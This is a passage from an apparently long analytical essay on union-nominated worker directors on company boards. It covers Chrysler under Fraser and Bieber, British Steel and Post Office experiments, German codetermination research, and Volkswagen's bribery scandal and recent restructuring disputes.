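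There is little sign that he had any effect on plant closures. He had no veto as a director, and the union made its later concessions under the threat of further closings, according to the World Socialist Web Site. He may have privately talked the board out of a closure, but no such case is on record.

The clearest account of Fraser opposing his colleagues concerns Iacocca's pay. In American Heritage's *Working for the Union*, Fraser said that at one of his last meetings the board gave Iacocca 150,000 shares, which he reckoned were worth about $4 million, despite his objections. While Iacocca was out of the room, Fraser argued with the other directors about the values of a society in which a man could make in five minutes many times what Fraser had earned in fifty years. He also warned them how the grant would look to the workers and the public. Over lunch, another director tried to cheer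 him up by asking him to imagine Henry Ford's face when he read the news. Fraser concluded that the real purpose of the grant was to get even with Ford for firing Iacocca.

The story is Fraser's own and shows him in a good light. But it describes a director who still spoke up after several years on the board, and who lost the vote on a matter where there could be little doubt how his members felt.

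Fraser also disagreed with Iacocca in public. In early 1984 Chrysler was suing to stop GM and Toyota from building small cars together at a plant in Fremont, California. Fraser supported the venture, which he thought would create ten or twelve thousand jobs, and said that without it GM might import the cars. His union also represented workers at GM, and he sided with the wider membership against the company on whose board he had served. A director who thought only of Chrysler would have had good reason to oppose the venture, because it would strengthen a competitor.

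### The contract the members refused

Fraser's two jobs conflicted in 1982. In September he and Chrysler agreed on a new contract that restored cost-of-living payments but gave no immediate raise and tied later ones to profits. He conceded that ratification might be difficult, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Chrysler wage-boost pact now up for ratification* (1982). He then tried hard to persuade the members that the company was still in danger.

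Meanwhile, Iacocca was boasting to the press about rising sales and the money Chrysler had made by selling its defence factories. The Harvard Crimson (1982) noted how odd it was that the union's president was pleading poverty for the company while the company's chairman described it as rich. The members had accepted three rounds of cuts and wanted a share if Chrysler was doing so well, so they rejected the contract overwhelmingly.

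The Christian Science Monitor editorial *Chrysler's missing board member* supposed that the union's leaders had recommended the deal because they had inside knowledge of Chrysler's weak finances. If so, the board seat had given Fraser better information, but he could not use it to win the workers' vote. Workers could not inspect the board papers, so they had to take the word of a man who sat with management, and Iacocca's remarks gave them a reason to doubt him.

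American members voted to stay at work until January and then reopen the talks. But about 10,000 Canadian members went on strike on 5 November after the union's executive turned down a last-minute plea from Iacocca, according to the caption of Russell's Toronto Star photograph *Chrysler walkout* (1982). Fraser, who had already been missing the board's discussions of labour matters, took leave from the board until the dispute was over.

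The strike soon forced layoffs at Chrysler's American plants, and the company's losses mounted. By mid-December Chrysler had agreed to an average raise of 75 cents an hour in the United States and 1.15 Canadian dollars in Canada, and had dropped the plan to tie raises to profits. The Christian Science Monitor's *Weighing impact of UAW-Chrysler strike settlement* put the cost to Chrysler at $75 million to $100 million. Fraser said he was unhappy that it had taken a strike to win a fair settlement.

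The members turned out to be right that Chrysler could pay. Fraser expected the company to report record profits for 1983, though nobody could have been sure of that in September 1982. He later said that the workers had given up a profit-sharing formula worth about $1,500 each for that year in return for money up front. A raise of 75 cents an hour comes to roughly the same sum over a year of full-time work and does not depend on profits.

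It is harder to say how much trust the union lost because of the seat itself. Workers had an obvious reason to vote against a contract with no raise, whoever sat on the board. The Monitor's editorial said that Fraser's collaboration with Chrysler was feeding nationalism among the Canadian workers, some of whom wondered whether to stay in an American union. The Canadian section left a few years later, but the encyclopedia entry *Bieber, Owen* links the break to friction over the 1984 contract talks at GM, where the union had no director.

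### Owen Bieber and the end of the seat

Iacocca maintained that Fraser sat on the board as an individual, while Fraser maintained that he represented the union. The disagreement began to matter when Fraser retired as the union's president in May 1983, because nobody had settled whether the seat was his or the union's. The two men had got on well from early on, and Time reported that Iacocca wanted Fraser to stay on as a director. After some wrangling, the seat went in 1984 to Owen Bieber, the new president of the UAW.

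Iacocca's preference shows mainly that he was more comfortable with a familiar, well-informed colleague than with a new one. The Los Angeles Times' *Chrysler to Drop Union President's Spot on Its Board* reports labour experts as saying that both Fraser and Bieber had often cast the only vote against the company's measures, which suggests that Iacocca had not tamed Fraser. Harley Shaiken, a professor of work and technology, said the seat had given the union early access to important information and an early chance to state its view, but quite limited influence.

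Money also explains little in Bieber's case. He earned about $30,000 as a director in 1990 and gave it to a university scholarship fund, according to The Roanoke Times' *Chrysler Board May Scrap UAW Seat* (1991).

In March 1991 Chrysler announced that it would ask shareholders to cut the board from 18 members to 13, and Bieber's seat was one of the five to be cut. The company said it wanted to save money and work more efficiently, and denied that it had ever reserved a seat for the union. Bieber called the denial "ridiculous" and the decision a grave mistake, but he made no threats and said the loss did not diminish the union's ability.

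Chrysler offended the union at an awkward time, when a recession had cut its sales and it might soon need help with costs again. The company probably judged, correctly, that the UAW would not fight for the seat. Appelbaum and Hunter write that after several years the union no longer treated the seat as an important bargaining aim.

The union had also failed to press a stronger claim to board seats. Chrysler's employees at one point owned about 25 per cent of the company, which would have corresponded to five directors on a board of 20, but the UAW never had more than one. Chrysler later bought the employees' shares back. IndustryWeek's *UAW Gets Seat on Chrysler Board* (2012) reported that Eric Perkins, a UAW official, joined the board in 2012 as the choice of a health-care trust for retired workers that owned 41.5 per cent of the company. A shareholder of that size is much harder to remove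 from a board than a union whose seat depends on the chairman's goodwill.

### Twenty-five union nominees

Other American unions got seats in the 1980s, usually when a struggling company gave its workers stock in exchange for lower wages. The unions wanted someone on the board to protect the workers' investment. Few had a larger plan for running companies jointly with management, and most companies with employee shareholders had no such director. Joseph Blasi, a labour scholar who sat on a steel company's board for its workers, told the Los Angeles Times in 1991 that he and a co-author had found more than 1,000 public companies with significant employee ownership, of which three had employee representatives on their boards.

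The fullest study of these directors is Larry Hunter's *Can Strategic Participation Be Institutionalized?* (1998), which draws on interviews from 1989 and 1990. Hunter spoke to 25 union nominees on the boards of 24 companies, according to Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where he taught. He examined how union leaders' attitudes, strategies and bargaining systems shaped the seats they asked for, and how those choices affected the kind of person who became a director. He also asked which arrangements seemed to help directors speak for employees or improve the company's decisions.

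Most nominees saw themselves as outside directors, like the bankers and retired executives around them, but thought they cared more about the company, brought another perspective and had a particular constituency. With very few exceptions, however, labour and management did not come to govern together in the boardroom. The nominees mostly ended up doing the traditional work of a board, watching over the shareholders' investment.

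Appelbaum and Hunter give three reasons. First, every director has a fiduciary duty. Second, by custom, outside directors seldom interfere except in a crisis, and they expect to reach agreement without open bargaining between interests. Third, managers who don't want to share control can withhold information and make decisions outside the board, even when sharing it would benefit the shareholders.

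Unions also chose people who were unlikely to behave as delegates. The machinists' union discouraged its active leaders from serving and often sent retired officials. Other unions nominated sympathetic lawyers, consultants or professors. One union leader told Hunter he worried most about loyalty to a single company, because he did not want his union "playing God" by picking winners in an industry. The same difficulty had put Fraser at odds with Iacocca over Toyota.

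A union that sends a professor avoids the conflict but loses much of Fraser's power, because a professor cannot call a strike. *Worker Representation on Boards of Directors* (Hammer, Currall and Stern, 1991) studied 14 American firms in the early 1980s and found that managers and workers had very different ideas of a worker director's job. Where workers had no other way to take part in decisions, opposition from managers and ordinary directors could make the seat useless for representing labour.

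Some nominees did have influence. They tended to know the industry, spend a lot of time on the job, and have the backing of a union that trained them and held a large block of shares. Having a second union director on the board also helped. A shrewd nominee could delay a decision by withholding approval, because the other directors disliked proceeding without agreement. Nominees could also warn that a plan would provoke the union and hurt the company in the long run, block the appointment of a hostile executive, or make the board explain executive pay to the workforce.

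Hunter's evidence comes from the directors themselves, so it is more reliable about how they understood the job than about what they achieved. People who have served for years on a board have some reason to overstate their influence, which makes it more striking that so few of them claimed to have shared in running the company.

### Trucks, airlines and steel

The trucking companies had perhaps the worst experience. After deregulation in 1980, several of them gave their workers stock in return for wage cuts, and the Teamsters, the drivers' union, also insisted on board seats. Some of its nominees hoped to discuss strategy with management, but the managers guarded their figures and made as many decisions as they could outside the boardroom. One nominee sued the managers of his own company. All of these seats disappeared as the companies went bankrupt or changed owners.

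Employee ownership did not prevent conflict either. At the Rath Packing Company, a meat packer, the union eventually went on strike even though its members owned the business. At Hyatt-Clark, the directors fought over whether money should go to wages or dividends. Eastern Airlines went bankrupt while its unions and managers were still fighting.

In 1994 United Airlines tried a similar arrangement on a larger scale, in which the pilots and the machinists took shares in the company and one board seat each. Their directors found it hard to separate the employees' interests as owners from their interests in pay and jobs. Contract talks in 1997 went badly. The machinists then fell out with the company over their attempt to organise its passenger service agents, and in the summer of 2000 the pilots' spokesmen denied accusations that pilots were deliberately working slowly. United did no better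 against its competitors than before, and none of the parties considered the scheme a success.

Unions did somewhat better in steel. In 1992 the United Steelworkers adopted a programme that sought a say at every level, from the shop floor to the board, along with protection against layoffs. In its 1993 and 1994 contracts, it won partnership agreements at the main steelmakers, including Bethlehem, National and LTV. Appelbaum and Hunter list fifteen companies that had union-nominated directors around 2000. Nine produced steel, other metals or iron ore, and four were airlines.

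Such arrangements remained rare nationally. Appelbaum and Hunter cite a review of 1,041 large labour contracts, of which only 27 provided for a full partnership in running the business. In 1999 they also surveyed 25 researchers who had studied cooperation between unions and managers, to find out whether cooperation on the shop floor tends to lead to a share in strategic decisions. Twelve gave usable answers, a very small sample but one consistent with the contract review. Five had seen no union influence on strategy, three had seen consultation, and four reported full partnerships, at five companies.

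In the steel industry, new working practices were associated with higher productivity and helped the mills return to profit. The directors' contribution is uncertain, because they were only one part of the programme, and both union officials and managers doubted that the partnerships had given the union the promised say in top-level decisions.

A dispute at LTV shows that the steelworkers' union's power lay in withdrawing its cooperation. LTV had promised to stay neutral when the union tried to organise workers at companies in which LTV held more than half the votes. LTV then took exactly 50 per cent of a new mill in Alabama, which the union regarded as a way to avoid the promise. The union suspended the partnership and left the problem-solving committees in LTV's plants. In the 1999 contract, LTV extended its promise to any steel business in which it had a material stake, and agreed to leave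 the Alabama venture if its partners would not remain neutral.

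## British Steel and the Post Office: two observed experiments with worker directors

Much of the evidence on American union directors comes from the directors themselves. In Britain, two state-owned employers let academics study their worker directors while they served, and at the Post Office the researchers sat in on board meetings. The British Steel Corporation at first made its worker directors give up their union posts, while the Post Office let its union nominees stay active in their unions and gave them a much larger share of the board's votes.

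### Steel: directors without a union post

British unions were slow to accept the idea of worker directors. In 1944 the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the national federation of unions, argued that unions "should maintain their complete independence" from the boards of nationalised industries. Ministers read the nationalisation laws as barring active trade unionists from the board of their own industry, because of the conflict of interest. The TUC softened its position in 1966. A year later, as steel came into public ownership, the TUC's steel committee agreed a worker-director scheme with the new corporation.

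The TUC's *Industrial Democracy* (1979) describes the original rules. The steel committee drew up a shortlist, and the corporation chose the directors from it. On appointment, the directors had to give up every union office. They sat on divisional boards, which only advised a managing director, and not on the corporation's main board. Executives often made the real decisions elsewhere. The scheme was meant to bring shop-floor experience to the boards and involve employees in making policy, but also to symbolise a new approach to labour relations.

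The first worker directors took up their posts in 1968. Brannen, Batstone and colleagues, four sociologists at the University of Bradford, studied the first three years. For *Employee Participation in the British Steel Corporation, 1970*, they interviewed 5 per cent of the manual workers and 10 per cent of the foremen, clerks and technicians at nine works with at least 2,000 employees each. They asked what the employees knew about the worker directors, how much power they thought the directors had, and how that compared with the influence of ordinary bargaining.

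*Trade Union, Managerial and Employee Perceptions of Organisational Participation and Democracy* (Bank, 2006) describes the team's 1976 book as highly critical of how the first twelve directors had done the job. Bank lists complaints that worker directors faced, including that they had cut themselves off from the shop floor, moved away from the unions' views and let management co-opt them. Other people made the opposite complaint, that they were subversives who would bring conflict into the boardroom.

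The TUC, which had helped design the scheme, reviewed it with British Steel in early 1972. It complained that the worker directors had too little contact with union branches, works councils and national officials, and so relied too much on management's viewpoint. The corporation had picked the directors, and its rules had removed their formal ties to the people they were supposed to speak for. If the TUC was right, these arrangements were enough to capture the directors without bribery.

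In March 1972 the two sides changed the rules. Directors could hold union office again and take part in consultation meetings, and each would concentrate on a particular group of works. The unions got more say in selecting candidates, although the corporation's chairman still made the final choice.

Bank reports that every director who wanted his old union post back won re-election, and thinks this disproves the charge that they had lost touch. The re-elections are good evidence that their workmates still trusted them, so the seats probably did little harm to the unions' credibility. They are weaker evidence about capture, since members who had not seen a director at work in the boardroom could re-elect him because they had known him for years.

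Bank's own research gave the directors' side. He and a co-author, K. Jones, recorded more than 200 hours of discussion with the eighteen directors then in office. The directors gave up part of every second weekend for six months, partly because they resented the Bradford book. British Steel ordered a special edition of the resulting book for use inside the corporation, which suggests that management was comfortable with what its worker directors said.

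Bank also argues that the directors' long experience of the industry made the boards' decisions more efficient, even on job cuts and plant closures. That may well be true, but helping a company carry out closures competently is different from restraining it.

For most of the 1970s only one worker director, Ward Griffiths, sat on British Steel's main board. In August 1978 the industry secretary, Eric Varley, added six trade unionists who worked full time for the corporation. He told Parliament that he wanted roughly equal numbers of managers, workers and independent members, plus two civil servants (Hansard, 1978). He hoped the new board would help the corporation recover from serious financial trouble. McGaughey (2017), in *Votes at Work in Britain*, calls the experience at British Steel mixed, largely because the union-nominated directors remained separated from management functions.

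### The Bullock report

By then the unions were asking for half the seats. The TUC reasoned that a minority of worker directors would share responsibility for decisions they could not change. A government inquiry chaired by the historian Alan Bullock largely agreed in January 1977. Its majority proposed letting unions in any private company with 2,000 or more employees call for a ballot of the workforce. If employees voted in favour, they would get as many directors as the shareholders, and the two groups would jointly choose a smaller, odd number of others. With six directors on each side and three chosen jointly, for example, neither side could win a vote alone.

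The Confederation of British Industry, the main employers' body, promised "unremitting hostility" to union members on boards. Three members of the inquiry signed a minority report that proposed giving employees a minority of seats on a supervisory board that could not initiate policy. Unions were also divided, and History & Policy's *Democracy in the workplace* (2010) records opposition from both their left and right wings, which preferred to bargain with companies from outside. Frank Chapple, the electricians' leader, thought worker directors would pick up management's outlook the way people who move to Australia end up talking like Australians.

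In 1978 the Labour government retreated to an offer of up to one third of board seats as a first step. It lost power in 1979 before passing a law.

### The Post Office: directors who stayed in the union

Bullock's inquiry covered only private companies, so the government dealt with the Post Office separately. The Post Office ran the mail and the telephones and employed about one in fifty British workers. In 1976, at Varley's request, its managers and unions began to discuss an experiment. An Act of 1977 enlarged the board from twelve members to nineteen.

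The new board started work in January 1978. Mosco (1987), in *Industrial Relations in Britain*, lists seven full-time managers, seven union nominees and five part-time members, two of whom represented consumers. If everyone attended, a majority was ten votes, so either the managers or the union nominees needed three part-time members to win.

The nominees kept their links to their unions, except that they could not be directly responsible for negotiating with the Post Office. This avoided the position Douglas Fraser was in at Chrysler. They served without pay or formal training in how a board works. Over the two years they held meetings around the country to tell union representatives and ordinary members what they had learned.

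The Post Office and its unions jointly invited the University of Warwick's industrial relations research unit to evaluate the experiment, as Hansard (1979) records. Eric Batstone, who had worked on the steel study, ran the research with Anthony Ferner and Michael Terry. They observed board meetings, read documents and interviewed the main participants, and published their findings in a 1983 book, *Unions on the Board*. The team saw managers working to keep the nominees out, which is more telling because people may behave better when a researcher is in the room.

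According to Mosco's summary of the book, meetings became shorter and fewer major matters reached the agenda. Managers withheld information from the nominees where they could, and moved much of the board's business to the Management Board, a committee of senior executives that had no union members and was supposed to be subordinate to the main board. The researchers concluded that managers had filtered out options in "a deliberate and conscious way" to limit what the board could discuss.

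The nominees spent much of their time learning the procedures and trying to get personnel and labour relations onto the agenda. The part-time members held the balance of power in decisions and generally sided with management. One union member said that the board might decide whether to go to war with China, but that other people fought the skirmishes that made the war unavoidable.

Alan Johnson, who later led the postal workers' union and became a Labour minister, was a young branch official in the union during the experiment. In a speech, Johnson (2014) said that the directors who had been on the board before the experiment soon began holding their own meeting before each full one and making the effective decisions there. He was not on the board and was speaking 35 years later, but the Warwick researchers, who did see the board at work, describe much the same evasion.

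The experiment therefore seems to have changed very little of what the Post Office did. Mosco thinks the main benefit to labour was the insight that nominees gained into how the board worked. That has some value to a union, but it is a modest gain for a group with seven of the nineteen votes. The nominees do not seem to have been captured, because they kept raising the subjects their members cared about, but managers made their decisions outside the boardroom.

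### Why it ended

The appointments ran out on 31 December 1979, seven months after Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives took office. Earlier that month the new industry secretary, Keith Joseph, told the House of Commons that he would let them lapse. He said that the experiment had always depended on agreement and that there was none (Hansard, 1979). The unions broadly wanted to carry on, but management and most of the independent members did not. The two consumer representatives also lost their seats.

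A minister in the House of Lords gave a fuller reason (Hansard, 1979). He said most of the board felt that the arrangement was not making the Post Office more efficient, which had been its purpose. When another peer asked about divided loyalties, he answered that the board had to pursue efficiency single-mindedly and also consult employees in depth, and that reconciling the two seemed to have "beaten" the people involved. He also praised the nominees' dedication.

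William Barlow, the Post Office's chairman, had sounded much happier in an annual report roughly eighteen months earlier, writing that the board had impressed him so far and was already contributing to major decisions. The union members thought that conservative managers had never given the experiment a fair chance, and that two years was too short a test because many large policies took that long to develop. The TUC asked for three more months so that unions and management could evaluate the experiment together.

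Labour members of Parliament disputed Joseph's claim that he had no choice. They pointed out that the minister appointed the board and that the law did not make the experiment depend on management's consent. Joseph replied, with some justice, that Labour's own ministers had promised to proceed by agreement. But his approach gave a veto to the managers whose conduct was in question. Two Labour members said that the Warwick report was highly critical of management's attitude, and one added that it strongly favoured continuing. Joseph admitted that he had received the report only two days before and had not read it.

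The independent members' opposition should count for more than the managers', since the independents had no managerial authority to protect. But they had generally sided with management on the board, and they had seen only the restricted version of the experiment that managers allowed.

The unions were less united than the vote to continue implied. Johnson recalls that few trade unionists supported the scheme, and that his union refused to put any senior officials on the board. The engineers who ran the telephone network were much keener, and a member of Parliament from their union told Joseph that they were fully committed to it. The postal union limited the damage to its credibility if the experiment failed by keeping its leaders off the board, but this also meant that people with less authority faced the Post Office's top executives.

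### Ties to the union, and the reaction to them

History & Policy's *Workers in the Boardroom* reports that Michael Gold, a professor who has studied worker directors across Europe, thinks they face much the same dilemma that opponents of public directors described in the 1970s. They can fit in with the board and risk "going native", or stay independent and make employers fear confrontation. British Steel's first rules created the problem of going native, and the Post Office's managers acted on their fear of confrontation.

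The evidence is reasonably consistent with the idea that union ties prevent capture, since the TUC itself traced the steel directors' reliance on management to their isolation. The evidence that union ties provoke backlash is weaker, because the schemes also gave their directors different amounts of power. The steel directors mostly advised, while the Post Office nominees held more than a third of the votes on the body that ran the company.

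British Steel's experience after 1972 suggests that managers cared more about worker directors' power than about their union membership. Its directors went back to holding union office, but the corporation did not close the scheme in response, and their number rose from twelve to eighteen. Managers had less reason to resist a union official on an advisory board than seven nominees at the Post Office who could outvote them with the help of three part-time members.

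Gold's interviews also suggest that the dilemma is not inevitable. The German, Dutch and Scandinavian worker directors he spoke to kept close ties with their unions and works councils, the elected bodies that represent staff inside a company, and hardly recognised the British worry that worker directors would come to side with management. He thinks worker directors can be effective only if the law requires them in every company above a certain size. British Steel's chairman made the final decision on who joined the divisional boards, and the Post Office nominees lost their seats as soon as management withdrew its consent.

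## Germany: worker directors by law, and Volkswagen

German law entitles employees of larger companies to elect part of the supervisory board, so managers cannot end worker representation by withholding their consent, as the Post Office's managers did. The rules of this system, called codetermination, depend on a company's size, legal form and age. Volkswagen has an unusual variant, in which the employees' directors and a state government can together outvote the majority owner.

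### Thirds, halves and the deciding vote

Employees elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with 500 to 2,000 employees, and half of it in larger ones. A 1951 law gave workers half the seats in coal, steel and mining companies with more than 1,000 employees. In 1952 parliament gave workers in other industries a third of the seats, and in 1976 it raised their share to half in companies with more than 2,000 employees.

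The boards of the biggest companies have 20 seats, ten for shareholders and ten for employees. If every director votes with their own side, the board ties and votes again. If it ties a second time, the chair gets two votes. The chair nearly always comes from the shareholders' side, because the shareholders' directors choose the chair alone if no candidate gets two thirds of the whole board. The shareholders therefore win by 11 votes to 10. They may not need the extra vote, since one employee seat goes to a representative of the managerial staff, who may side with the executives.

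Worker directors can win a vote only if a shareholder director abstains or votes with them. On a 20-seat board, one abstention is enough, because it turns a tie into a majority of ten to nine. On a nine-seat board under the one-third rule, the three worker directors would have to win over two of the six shareholder directors. Half the seats therefore give workers much more power than a third when the shareholder directors disagree, but not when they are united.

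Votes seldom divide the board this way. According to interview research cited in *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019), most supervisory board decisions are unanimous. The worker directors usually also sit on the works council, whose agreement management needs on matters such as working hours, so executives who override them in the boardroom may soon need their cooperation on the council.

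### Firms founded before and after 10 August 1994

The American economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling expected codetermination to ruin companies. They wrote in 1979 that workers at a firm would begin "eating it up", by which they meant turning its assets into their own consumption. Capital would become hard to raise, and the country would have less equipment, fewer jobs and lower incomes. Economists call part of this argument the hold-up problem. Owners cannot easily recover the money they spend on a factory, so workers with enough power can wait until it is built and then demand a share of the returns. Owners who expect this will build less.

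The prediction is hard to test by comparing companies with and without worker directors, because those with them tend to be larger and to differ in many other ways. A change in the law in 1994 gave researchers a better comparison. Until then, nearly every German stock corporation had to give workers a third of the seats, however few people it employed. Parliament abolished the rule for those incorporated after 10 August that year, unless they grew past 500 employees, but older ones had to keep their worker directors permanently.

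Jäger and colleagues used wage data from social security records to compare stock corporations founded in the two years before the cut-off with those founded in the two years after it. A firm founded in 1993 might pay more than one founded in 1995 simply because it is older, so the researchers also looked at limited liability companies founded in the same years, for which the rules had not changed. A difference due only to age should appear among those companies too, and the researchers could subtract it. They found no sign that founders had timed their incorporation to avoid worker directors, or that one group had gone out of business faster than the other.

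They estimated that firms with worker directors paid between 0.4 and 2.3 per cent more, a difference too small to distinguish from no effect. The main comparisons ruled out an effect above about 4 per cent. In the United States, studies typically put the pay advantage of union members at 10 to 20 per cent. Worker directors also did not change the pay gap between employees in the same firm or raise the workers' share of the firm's income. Among firms both with and without worker directors, a firm that produced 10 per cent more per worker paid only about 0.7 per cent more.

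The investment results contradict Jensen and Meckling. Firms with worker directors had more fixed capital, both in total and per worker, and their output per worker was 2 to 8 per cent higher. The researchers found no fall in revenue or employment.

This is strong evidence that a minority of worker directors does not deter investment, but weaker evidence about what such directors can restrain. Fewer than a tenth of the companies in the sample passed 500 employees, so few resembled Volkswagen. The study also compared boards where worker directors held a third of the seats with boards where they held none, not with boards where they held half. Wages are a poor measure of a director's influence as well, because German unions and employers' associations negotiate most pay agreements for whole industries. A director might persuade the board to keep a plant open without raising anyone's wages.

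Older research suggests that a larger share of seats might matter more. Jäger and colleagues cite a 1981 study by Jan Svejnar, which found that wages in iron, steel and mining rose by about 6 per cent after the 1951 law. That law gave workers half the seats and shareholders no tie-breaking vote. But Svejnar had only average wages for whole industries, and other changes in German steel and coal in the 1950s may also have affected wages. Research on the 1976 law, which did give shareholders the tie-breaking vote, found only small effects on labour costs.

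### Finland, France and ten national reforms

In 1991, Finland gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation. In *Voice at Work* (2025), Harju, Jäger and Schoefer compared firms that employed 150 to 250 people in 1988 with firms that employed 50 to 149. They used 1988 figures so that a firm could not change its group by dismissing a few people once the law was coming.

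The Finnish law raised wages slightly, according to *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026). Productivity, investment and firms' chances of survival also tended to improve, with the clearest gain in output per worker. However, Finnish employers and workers negotiate the form of representation firm by firm, and often agree to something closer to exchanging information than sharing power. The results therefore support the idea that managers benefit from listening to workers, but they don't show that workers can stop managers from doing something.

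Company owners do not seem to think that worker directors harm them much. If they did, many firms would stop hiring just below the number of employees at which the law applies, and researchers have not found firms clustered there.

Studies of individual firms could miss effects on a whole economy, for example if investors moved their money abroad. Jäger, Schoefer and Shakked Noy therefore examined ten major codetermination reforms, using data on 14 European democracies from 1960 to 2019. They compared each reforming country with a weighted mix of other countries whose economies had followed a similar path before the reform. They found no significant effect on the growth of wages, productivity or national income per person, or on labour's share of income. The margins of error were wide, so the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

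France is a harder test, because its unions and employers get on much worse than those in Germany or Finland. In *A Seat at the Table* (2025), Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke studied the introduction of worker directors at large French firms in 2015. Jäger and Schoefer say the results were similar to the German and Finnish ones, which makes it less likely that codetermination is harmless only where the two sides already get on well.

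### Who pays for half the seats

Shareholders may lose more when workers get half the board seats rather than a third. In *Capital, Labor, and the Firm* (2004), Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid compared large listed German companies and found that those where worker directors held half the seats traded at a 31 per cent discount to those where they held a third. Gorton and Schmid concluded that worker directors had used their influence to steer companies away from shareholders' interests.

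The discount may reflect other differences between large companies and very large ones, since the law separates the two groups by size and companies can move from one to the other as they hire or dismiss people. Jäger and colleagues based their own study on founding dates partly to avoid this problem. If worker directors did cause a gap that large, they had a good deal of power despite the chair's extra vote.

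Kim, Maug and Schneider's *Labor Representation in Governance as an Insurance Mechanism* (2018) also studied the 2,000-employee threshold but reached a milder conclusion. When an industry did badly, skilled employees were less likely to lose their jobs at companies where workers held half the board seats. In return, they earned about 3.3 per cent less. Unskilled workers got no such protection, and shareholders were neither better nor worse off.

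That study may explain why researchers find little evidence that worker directors raise wages. Worker directors could be using their influence to protect jobs instead, mainly those of the skilled employees who are most likely to sit on works councils and boards. It also means that a movement's board seats can bring real gains to only some of the people it represents.

Jäger and Schoefer attribute the small effects partly to the voting rules, since shareholders can nearly always outvote the workers. Many European firms also consult their employees informally, so a board seat adds little to what workers can already say. Where the law provides for worker directors, it usually also provides for strong unions and job protection, which may already have dealt with the problems a director would raise.

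Volkswagen is a good place to examine the first of these reasons, because the shareholders there cannot always outvote the workers.

### Twelve votes in Wolfsburg

Lower Saxony, the state where Volkswagen has its headquarters, is the company's second-largest shareholder and has two of the 20 seats on its supervisory board. Workers have ten. The state's premier has obvious reasons to protect jobs in Wolfsburg, where the headquarters is, and in other towns whose residents elect the state government. If the state and worker directors vote together, they win by 12 to 8, and the chair's extra vote cannot change the result. Porsche SE, the holding company of the Porsche and Piëch families, can therefore be outvoted on the board even though it owns a majority of the voting shares.

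The VW Law, a federal statute passed when the government privatised the company in 1960, adds a second protection. The board can set up or relocate a production site only with the consent of two thirds of its members, or 14 out of 20. Seven directors can therefore block such a decision. The workers have ten, so they can block it without the state's help, though they need that help to win an ordinary vote. The law does not mention plant closures, so its protection is less certain if a site gets no new model to build.

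Executives have good reason to avoid a fight with a group this strong. Fortune (2024) noted that clashes with the union over efficiency had brought down earlier chief executives. In the 1990s, Volkswagen's personnel director began secretly paying the workers' most powerful representative.

### Peter Hartz and Klaus Volkert

Klaus Volkert became head of Volkswagen's works council in 1990 and also sat on the supervisory board. He belonged to IG Metall, the metalworkers' union, which represents most of the company's workers. His counterpart in management was Peter Hartz, the personnel executive, who later gave his name to Germany's unemployment benefit reforms. In 1993 the two sides agreed on a four-day week with lower pay, a deal that saved about 30,000 jobs and was admired abroad.

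German law treats membership of a works council as an unpaid office. Members keep the wage they would have earned in their ordinary job, and the company may not reward or punish them for what they do on the council. Volkert thought someone with his responsibilities should earn as much as a senior manager. From the mid-1990s Hartz approved secret bonuses for him that came to almost €2 million over about ten years. Volkswagen also paid Volkert's Brazilian lover some €400,000 for work she largely did not do. Klaus-Joachim Gebauer, a personnel manager, organised trips for works council members and charged the company for luxury hotels and prostitutes.

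The scheme came to light in the summer of 2005, during an inquiry into managers who had set up front companies to win business from Volkswagen. Volkert and Hartz resigned. Hartz confessed, and in January 2007 a court in Braunschweig gave him a suspended sentence of two years and a fine of €576,000. A year later the court sentenced Volkert to two years and nine months in prison.

This is the clearest case in the history of worker directors of executives buying a critic. It is less certain what they got for the money. The courts did not have to establish that Volkert had changed a vote, because the payments were a crime either way. The four-day week suggests that he and Hartz were already making compromises, which many of Volkert's members wanted, before most of the money changed hands. But an executive would not spend €2 million of company money on Volkert unless his goodwill mattered, and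 Volkert could no longer oppose Hartz without the risk that Hartz would expose or withdraw his second income.

German unions already had a rule against a milder form of this danger. Their members on supervisory boards must give most of their directors' fees to a foundation that funds research and scholarships. The rule covers fees that the company publishes, but not secret payments. Volkert's power also came from being both head of the works council and a director, so Hartz could influence both positions by paying one person.

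Even without bribery, the proper pay for a works council leader remained unclear. Bernd Osterloh, who succeeded Volkert in both roles, earned as much as €750,000 in one year. Prosecutors charged four former managers with overpaying Osterloh and other works council members. A court acquitted them, but in January 2023 the Federal Court of Justice overturned the acquittals and ordered a new trial. Osterloh's pay was at least on the company's books, and he argued that he could have had a senior management job instead. Still, workers who hear that their representative earns ten times what they do may wonder whether he is on their side.

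The workers kept their ten seats after the scandal because the seats legally belonged to the workforce, not to Volkert. The next works council leader was soon fighting management over job cuts.

### 2024: a strike and then a vote

In September 2024 Volkswagen's management warned that it might close plants in Germany for the first time. The company was losing sales in China, and its German factories had become expensive to run. During the months of talks that followed, workers held short warning strikes. In December the company and IG Metall agreed to cut up to 35,000 German jobs, according to Euronext's chronology of the restructuring.

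The workers made large concessions but won some protections in return. According to Autocar's *Volkswagen to cut 35,000 jobs by 2030*, Oliver Blume, the chief executive, had called for deep pay cuts and said that closures were essential. The deal spared the plants at Zwickau and Emden but left the smaller ones at Osnabrück and Dresden in doubt. The company also promised no compulsory redundancies before the end of 2030.

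The union and management reached the agreement before the supervisory board approved it. The board seats may have helped indirectly, since Blume knew he would have trouble getting closures past the board. But the strikes put pressure on the company at the same time, so nobody can say how much the seats contributed.

### 2026: the board refuses, then agrees

The second round is a better test, because the union's contract barred it from calling strikes over pay and conditions until the end of 2026. In June, reports described a new plan that would double the job cuts already under way, close four German plants and move the passenger car and component businesses into separate companies. The unions worried that this separation might weaken the protections of the VW Law.

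The supervisory board met on 9 July and did not approve the plan. Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian business newspaper, attributes the defeat to opposition from Lower Saxony and the unions. This case comes closest so far to showing that board seats worked, because the plan failed while the union could not strike. But the workers had other means of pressure. In its newspaper, the Volkswagen Works Council (2026) gave Blume a day to address the workforce about the rumoured plan. If he refused, the council would call simultaneous meetings at all the company's sites after the summer break and summon the executives to them.

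The paper could not report what had happened in the boardroom. The Volkswagen Works Council said only that closures were out of the question, and reminded readers that anyone who revealed the board's confidential business risked a fine or even prison. So workers learned from journalists that their representatives had apparently stopped the plan.

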